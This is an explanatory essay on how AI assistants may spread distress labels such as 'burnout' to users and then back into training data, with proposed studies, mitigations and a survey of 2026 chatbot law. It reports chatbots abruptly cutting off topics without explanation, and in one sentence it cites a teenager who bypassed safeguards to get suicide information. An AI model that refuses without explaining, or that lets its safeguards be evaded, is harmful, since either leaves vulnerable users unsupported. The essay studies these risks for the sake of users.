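These differences would mainly test whether a label lasts longer once ChatGPT can remember it, because ChatGPT could suggest "burnout" in a first conversation without any memory. The delay between regions would have to be long enough for people's descriptions of themselves to change. People who agree to a prompt may differ from people who get a feature automatically, so researchers should compare everyone who was offered the feature, whether or not they accepted.

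Researchers could also compare languages by translating the same few hundred complaints into several of them and counting how often an assistant's replies use "burnout" in each one. If assistants influence self-descriptions, the word should spread faster among users in the languages where the assistant uses it more. Translations are never exact, though, and speakers of different languages follow different news.

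Social media, awareness campaigns and changes in access to care could all produce the same pattern. A popular video might teach a label to users and non-users alike. A campaign might put the same word into people's conversations and into a model's training text. If more people can see a doctor, more will have a diagnosis to report, regardless of what their assistant tells them. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that heavy media coverage could strengthen any looping effect of the term "AI psychosis". Such coverage would also make it nearly impossible to tell whether someone had learned the term from a chatbot or from the news.

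Researchers can separate these causes by comparing labels that assistants overuse with labels they rarely use. In the Polish study, models overused "borderline" and almost never used "narcissistic". If assistants influence how people describe themselves, "borderline" should become more common relative to "narcissistic" in heavy users' self-descriptions, with a much smaller shift among everyone else.

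The main diagnostic manuals are moving from named types of personality disorder towards ratings of severity, but the models Drożdż and colleagues tested seemed to favour the old names, possibly because those are still common online. If assistants help to preserve the old names, their users should give them up more slowly than other people do. To test this, researchers would need to know which words each person used beforehand, because someone who reads a lot about personality disorders may also use assistants more.

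### How far researchers have followed one word

No study appears to have followed a distress label through all five links. The nearest case is "delve", one of the words ChatGPT overuses that became more common in academic talks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that the overuse of such words probably came from post-training on human feedback rather than from the original training text.

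Because academic talks may be scripted, Yakura and colleagues also analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. To estimate how often speakers would have used "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

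Thirteen to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above that estimate. The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. The researchers also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then. They found almost no upward turn in the words it favours most, which suggests that the change began with its actual release.

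*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious, noting that many of these words were already becoming more common, so AI may have amplified a trend that people started. To support a stronger causal claim, researchers would have to track individual speakers over a long period and measure how much AI-written language each encountered. The false release dates partly answer this objection, and the mug-and-cup experiment shows that a chatbot can pass on a word, but neither shows that a particular podcaster learned "delve" from ChatGPT.

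Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the estimate, at about the time the word became known as a sign of AI writing. Later GPT models also began to remove it when editing text. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided the word and that OpenAI reacted too. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common. A label for distress might also lose its appeal once people recognised it as something chatbots say, so researchers who measured its use only once could easily mistake a fashion for a lasting change.

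Nobody has shown that "delve" entered a successor model's training data through people who had learned it from ChatGPT, and the successors ended up using it less. To study "burnout" in the same way, researchers would need comparison words whose use is affected by the same layoffs, campaigns and news, but not by assistants. Those events also affect the use of close synonyms such as "exhaustion", but an assistant that says "burnout" may well use those synonyms too.

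### Where the direct evidence stops

| Link | Experimental evidence | Observational evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories enter the model | First-person reactions in training text changed models' beliefs | Drożdż and colleagues found that models favour some diagnoses | Tracing one label from training text to replies |
| The model interprets the user | Editing a model's view of a user's intent changed its refusals | Small models' replies varied with estimated distress | Editing estimated distress and counting the labels in replies |
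| The user takes up the description | Sandra and colleagues changed self-diagnosis with a workshop, and Yakura and colleagues changed word choice with a chatbot | Psychologists' reports, chat logs and podcasts | A trial in which an assistant suggests a label for distress |
| The user's words return to training | None | Company policies allow it | A count of adopted labels in real training data |
| The developer trains the next model | Models trained on AI-written text lost variety | None for distress labels | A successor trained on the words of people its predecessor influenced |
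| The whole loop | None | None | All five links for one label |

Unlike the other links, the fourth could be tested with data already in company records. A developer could count how often its assistant used a label first, how often the user later repeated it, and how many of those messages remained in the training data after filtering. Outsiders can't make these counts because they can read only the company's policies.

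### Closing the loop in an experiment

Researchers could test the last link by training two copies of a small open model in the same way. One would train only on text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The other would train on the same text, with part of it replaced by later writing of the same kinds and length. Both models would then answer several hundred ambiguous complaints, and the researchers would count the labels in each model's answers.

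If the two models used labels in the same proportions, that would be evidence against the loop, because people's writing about distress would have either not shifted or shifted too little to matter in training. A difference would be weaker evidence for the loop, because later writing also reflects world events and awareness campaigns, and AI wrote some of it. Removing suspected AI text would help with only the last problem.

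Random assignment could solve the rest of the problem:

1. Volunteers with ambiguous complaints talk to one of two assistants, one that usually suggests "anxiety" and one that usually suggests "stress".
2. A month later, the volunteers describe how they have been, in their own words and without an assistant.
3. The researchers train two identical models, one on each group's descriptions.
4. Both models answer the same new complaints from other people.

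Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first assistant says "anxiety" 70% of the time and the second 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the volunteers' descriptions then differ by 10 points and the two new models by 4, one trip round the loop has kept a tenth of the original gap. A second trip at the same rate would leave 0.4 points, and the effect would soon disappear. If the new models differed by more than 40 points, the gap would grow with each trip.

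A few hundred volunteers might be enough, since a few hundred short reactions noticeably changed the models that Wu and colleagues trained. Both labels would have to be reasonable descriptions of the volunteers' complaints, and the researchers would have to explain the experiment afterwards. The new models would learn only from people an assistant had influenced. These conditions would strongly favour the loop, so finding no difference would be strong evidence against it. Finding a difference would show that the loop can close, but not how much of the effect would remain among the millions of other texts in a commercial model's training data.

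Only a developer could measure whether training on users' chats changes how often a model's replies name a condition. It could run the same post-training twice, with and without the chats, give both models the same complaints, and publish the two rates. No developer appears to have done so.

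## Ways to weaken the loop and what they cost

Developers could try to weaken the loop without waiting for these experiments. The bluntest way would be to stop assistants from naming any condition that the user hasn't named first. Nora's assistant would then never suggest the word "burnout" to her, but assistants would also withhold the word from people it would have helped.

### When a label helps and when it hurts

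The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the best-known argument for having the word. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) she describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an important part of their lives because their society has no shared concept for it. The concept is missing because people like them had little say in shaping the shared concepts. One of her examples is Wendy Sanford, an American who became depressed after her son's birth in the 1960s. Sanford blamed herself, and her husband blamed her too. Then she heard other women discuss postpartum depression at a meeting, and in less than an hour she stopped seeing her misery as a personal failing.

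An assistant can offer a word like that at three in the morning, to someone who would never go to a meeting. But it mostly passes on existing words, so it would help less with an experience nobody has named. Unlike Sanford, Nora also doesn't meet other women with the same trouble.

People who learn late in life that they are autistic describe a similar relief. Leedham, Thompson and colleagues (2020) interviewed eleven women diagnosed after the age of 40. The women looked back on their lives in light of the diagnosis, and many became less critical of themselves. Some also faced relatives or professionals who doubted them. Eleven volunteers can't show how common such relief is, and a clinician had confirmed the label in each case.

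Other studies link labels to lower expectations. Tally Moses (2009) interviewed 54 American adolescents in mental health treatment and found that those who described themselves in psychiatric terms reported more self-stigma and depression than those who didn't. Isaac Ahuvia and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,400 American college students, about a fifth of whom said they had depression. These students felt less able to control their depression than others with the same level of symptoms, and were more inclined to dwell on how terrible things were. Both studies are correlational, so people who already felt powerless may have been more willing to adopt the label.

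An experiment by Joshua Kemp, James Lickel and Brett Deacon (2014) avoids that problem. They gave a sham biological test to students who had been depressed and told some of them that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression. Those students became more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their moods, and they did not blame themselves any less. Since all the students had a history of depression, the harm came from the explanation rather than the label. A developer should therefore pay as much attention to what its assistant adds to a label as to the label itself. Telling Nora "this sounds like burnout, which often eases when the workload changes" gives her something to try, while "you have burnout" may only give her a way to describe herself.

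### Who is right about what Nora feels?

Designers also have to decide what an assistant should do when a user rejects its description of them. Philosophers disagree about how much authority people have on what they themselves feel.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008) that people are often wrong even about what they are feeling now. When his wife tells him he seems angry about doing the dishes, he examines himself sincerely and finds no anger, but he thinks she is usually right because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. By this reasoning, an assistant could know better than Nora. However, it has only two sentences to go on, while Schwitzgebel's wife can see his face and has been married to him for years.

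Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), objects to treating self-knowledge as detective work. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky and makes up her mind. Moran describes a patient whose analyst convinces her, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. When she considers whether that person did betray her, she may conclude that they didn't. She then knows about her own attitude only as an outsider might. Nora could be in the same position if she accepted an assistant's evidence that she resents her job but couldn't think of a reason to resent it.

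In "Self-Interpreting Animals" (1985), Charles Taylor argues that describing a feeling can also help make it what it is, so finding new words for it can change it. He adds that some words still fit better than others and that people can deceive themselves. If he is right, Nora's dread may have been vague until the word "burnout" turned it into resentment of her employer.

Taylor's view is a problem for the trials proposed earlier, which treat a person's state and their report of it as separate. The two are easier to separate for some parts of distress than for others. Nora sleeps five hours however she describes it. But she may not resent her employer until she sees her tiredness as something the employer has done to her, and then no interviewer could measure the resentment apart from that interpretation.

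*Mental AI* avoids having to settle the dispute. It accepts that people can misunderstand themselves and that a clinician, friend or computer may notice something they have missed. It still gives the person a special standing because she has to live with whatever follows from the interpretation. That standing consists of four powers:

- **Refusal:** Nora can tell the assistant not to interpret her mood, or not to use its interpretation.
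- **Delay:** she can put off any conclusion until she has explained more.
- **Override:** she can replace "burnout" with her own account, and later replies have to follow it.
- **Contestation:** if an employer or clinic acts on the inference, she can ask for reasons and appeal.

No one has yet tested whether these powers make a reliable difference to overreliance, the correction of errors or people's sense of control. If they affect none of these reliably, the case for them would need revising, according to the preprint that proposes them.

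### Changing what the assistant says

An assistant could describe Nora's trouble before naming it. It might repeat that she is tired all the time and dreads work, ask how long this has gone on and how she is sleeping, and only then mention that burnout, depression and a thyroid problem can all look like this. Such a reply follows two recommendations from *Mental AI*, to separate what the user said from what the assistant infers and to offer several possibilities when the evidence fits more than one.

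In the earlier worked example with "anxiety" and "stress", half of all people adopted the assistant's word, and the share who said "anxiety" rose from 60% to 75%. If more tentative replies halved that uptake to a quarter, and nothing else changed, the share would settle at about 64%. Halving uptake would remove nearly three quarters of the drift, because people who don't adopt the word also don't feed it back to the next model.

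Two experiments suggest that small additions can make people less suggestible. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or click to see it than when the advice simply came with an explanation. They also liked these versions least. In the ADHD trial by Sandra and colleagues, a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect weakened the workshop's influence on self-diagnosis. But neither experiment involved an assistant that named a user's distress, and nobody has tested whether people are less likely to adopt an assistant's description of them when it lists several possibilities.

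In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues give a reason to think that people in distress need more help of this kind than other users. They cite research in which acute distress made people more likely to accept new information as fact and to act on it as an instruction. In interview studies they review, some users relied on chatbots to confirm psychiatric diagnoses, and one described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science".

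They borrow role induction from psychotherapy, in which a therapist explains at the outset what she can and can't do and treats the client as the expert on their own experience. A chatbot could do this when a conversation turns from spreadsheets to a user's marriage, then ask what kind of support the user wants and provide that kind of support. They also propose letting users see how the conversation might have gone under a different school of therapy. If Nora could compare a reply about her workload with one about her habits of thought, she would be more likely to notice that each is an interpretation.

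Pendse and colleagues haven't tested these ideas, and they acknowledge the main drawback. Many people turn to chatbots because they can get a reply without any barriers, so explaining roles and limits first could put off someone who has nowhere else to go. They suggest measuring both people's sense of agency and their willingness to keep using the support, since a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. More information could also backfire by making an assistant seem more authoritative. Pendse and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI systems tested whether people understood the explanations.

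### Correctable notes and the Attribution Shield

Users can already read and delete ChatGPT's memories. *Mental AI* asks for more, because a correction achieves nothing unless it changes later replies. If Nora deletes "User has burnout" but the assistant can still search the old chats, it may write the same note again. A better note would record where the label came from, for example "Assistant suggested burnout on 3 March; user agreed", and would expire unless she renewed it. This would make the product less convenient, since someone with a long-standing diagnosis wouldn't want to confirm it every few months.

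Bogdan-Andrei Lungu's "de-looping" goes further. According to UBB, the Romanian university where Lungu is a doctoral student, his 2025 article "Machines looping me" uses mental health chatbots to show how machine learning can reduce people to data profiles. It proposes technical and ethical measures that would break such cycles and make them transparent. Breaking a loop and making it transparent are different aims. A readable memory lets Nora see the loop but doesn't stop it, while a temporary chat breaks it for that conversation without making it visible to her. De-looping is an ethical framework, and Lungu hasn't tested it as an intervention.

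The Attribution Shield, which Dash and colleagues built after their study of ChatGPT's memories, acts before a note exists. It works in three steps.

1. A language model reads the user's message and predicts what ChatGPT might save from it.
2. If the prediction contains sensitive information, the tool warns the user.
3. It suggests a more general wording. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

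Dash and colleagues tested a tool that rewrites users' messages so that they tie less information to the user. They took about 36 messages that had led to memories and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewritten version attributed less to the person. It chose the rewritten version in 94.4% of cases for one method and in all cases for another, and two of the researchers checked the pairs and mostly agreed. The paper reports that over 94% of the rewritten messages prevented attribution, but the test showed only that they attributed less. Such messages could still lead to memories, and the test didn't measure whether ChatGPT saved fewer. The researchers judged that the replies stayed useful in about nine cases out of ten, but they never gave the tool to users.

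With the shield, Nora's question might become "What causes constant tiredness and dread of work?" That would keep a claim about her out of ChatGPT's notes and out of any training data drawn from the chat. The assistant would also have less information about her, so it would probably reply with a general list. She might still recognise herself in the entry for burnout, so the shield protects the user model much better than it prevents uptake.

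### Changing the training data

A developer could weaken the last two links without changing anything Nora sees. It would first need provenance records showing where each piece of training text came from. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 datasets, so such records are feasible for whole collections. To study the loop, a developer would need finer records showing whether the assistant or the user first used a label in a conversation.

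It could then give echoed words less weight. A language model normally learns by making each word $x_i$ in its training text more probable, given the words before it. Weights $w_i$ change how much each word counts:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A developer could weaken the loop by giving less weight in training to words that the assistant used before the user did. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that users write "burnout" 1,000 times, and that the assistant had said it first in 400 of those cases. If the developer gives these 400 uses a weight of 0.25 and the rest a weight of 1, the word counts 700 times instead of 1,000. The developer would also have to give less weight to the assistant's own suggestions, or the next model would still learn to make them.

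But an echoed label may be correct. People who have never seen a doctor are the most likely to get their first accurate word for their experience from an assistant, and down-weighting echoes would give their accounts less weight than those of people with better care. The method would also miss borrowed words in Nora's public posts, because there is no earlier chat to trace them to.

Keeping human text from before ChatGPT is simpler, and mixing real records with synthetic ones limited the damage in the medical experiments described earlier. But old text preserves old mistakes. The main American psychiatric manual classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and older writing about autism is mostly about boys. In Fricker's terms, a model tied too closely to such text would keep the gaps that people have since worked to fill. Old text may be more useful as a baseline. A developer could compare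 how often each new model names a condition with how often people did in 2021, and investigate large differences without assuming that the older figure was right.

Developers could try all of these measures on small models without involving anyone in distress. None has published such a test for distress labels.

### When a category may save a life

The case for vagueness is weakest when someone is in danger. An assistant can't direct a suicidal user to a crisis line unless the system recognises suicidal thinking, which requires a category for it. *Mental AI* accepts that emergencies lower the threshold for acting on an inference. More generally, it proposes giving an interpretation more authority when the evidence is stronger and less when the consequences are serious or hard to reverse.

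Asking about suicide doesn't seem to plant the idea. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to surveys with or without questions about suicide. Students who were asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than those who weren't, even among students already at high risk. An assistant is therefore unlikely to harm Nora by asking her directly whether she has thought of killing herself. But the study only tested survey questions, and telling someone that she sounds suicidal may have a different effect.

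A vague reply can also delay treatment. Max Marshall and colleagues (2005) reviewed 26 studies of people with a first episode of psychosis and found that those who had waited longer for treatment tended to do worse six and twelve months later. Some of that link could exist because slow-developing illnesses may be harder to notice and harder to treat. Even so, the link is a good reason not to let someone believe he is merely stressed. OpenAI's sample reply to the man who believed aircraft were stealing his thoughts could delay his treatment, unless the conversation also leads him to a doctor. In Nora's case, a vague reply might do harm by leaving out the thyroid problem, which a blood test could find.

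A system can detect a category without telling the user about it. For example, a classifier can trigger a helpline banner without the assistant calling anyone depressed, which gives most of the safety benefit with less risk of spreading a label. But the user can't contest an inference she doesn't know about. Pendse and colleagues describe users who felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot cut off a subject without explanation, and some who then found ways around the block. They cite a teenager who got information about suicide by bypassing safeguards and later killed himself. Briefly explaining why the banner appeared would tell the user about the concern without giving a diagnosis.

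The Attribution Shield would be dangerous in conversations with people in crisis. If it turned "I want to die" into a general question about suicide, it would remove the sign that the person needed help. Any such tool would have to detect crisis messages itself and leave them unchanged.

### The law in late 2026

American states have passed laws on both AI therapy and companion chatbots, which act like a friend or romantic partner. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but these bans differ in what they prohibit. Tennessee's law concerns AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, whereas Maine's prohibits AI from providing therapy at all (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026).

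The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is an early law on AI in therapy and among the strictest. Its stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. The National Law Review reports that the Act also forbids licensed professionals from using AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and that it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Nevada's law covers systems programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A general assistant that tells Nora she sounds burnt out probably falls outside both laws, since nobody built or sold it as a therapist.

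*U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes two other approaches. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to identify themselves as AI, and it bars suppliers from selling users' health details or sharing them with outsiders. This may not stop a supplier from training its own model on those details. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Illinois restricts this kind of inference, but its rule applies to therapists, while New York's applies to companies that run companion chatbots. A company that offered both companion chatbots and tools for therapists would need to keep them clearly separate.

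New York has since gone further for children. A law signed on 28 October prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 903 would have restricted therapists' use of AI, including to detect emotions, according to the California State Senate. It passed its final votes with one legislator against, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records the governor's veto on 30 September. An existing California law, SB 243, requires chatbots to follow safety rules with users who show distress or suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a new law, SB 923, that lets people ask a business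 to delete information it has collected about them as well as from them. That might cover an assistant's notes about Nora, but deleting a note wouldn't change a model that had already been trained on it.

Diagnosis falls mainly under older laws. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease, so a company that disclaims that intention may well avoid the device rules. Licensing laws apply when a chatbot claims a qualification. Lopopolo reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May after one of its characters posed as a psychiatrist, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help.

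The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer could break it by using AI to detect stress in an employee's voice, but not by using AI to infer the same stress from the words of the employee's emails.

| Rule | Link it touches | What it leaves alone |
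|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | Interpretation and uptake, in therapy | Labels from general assistants |
| Utah's chatbot law | Return of words, through sale or sharing | A supplier's own training |
| New York's companion law | Interpretation, which it requires for self-harm | Ordinary distress |
| California's SB 923 | Stored user models and return of words, if the user asks | Models already trained |
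| EU ban on emotion recognition | Interpretation, at work and school | Inferences from text |

None of these rules sets a standard for when a general assistant may suggest a label, or requires developers to check their training data for labels that their own assistant supplied.
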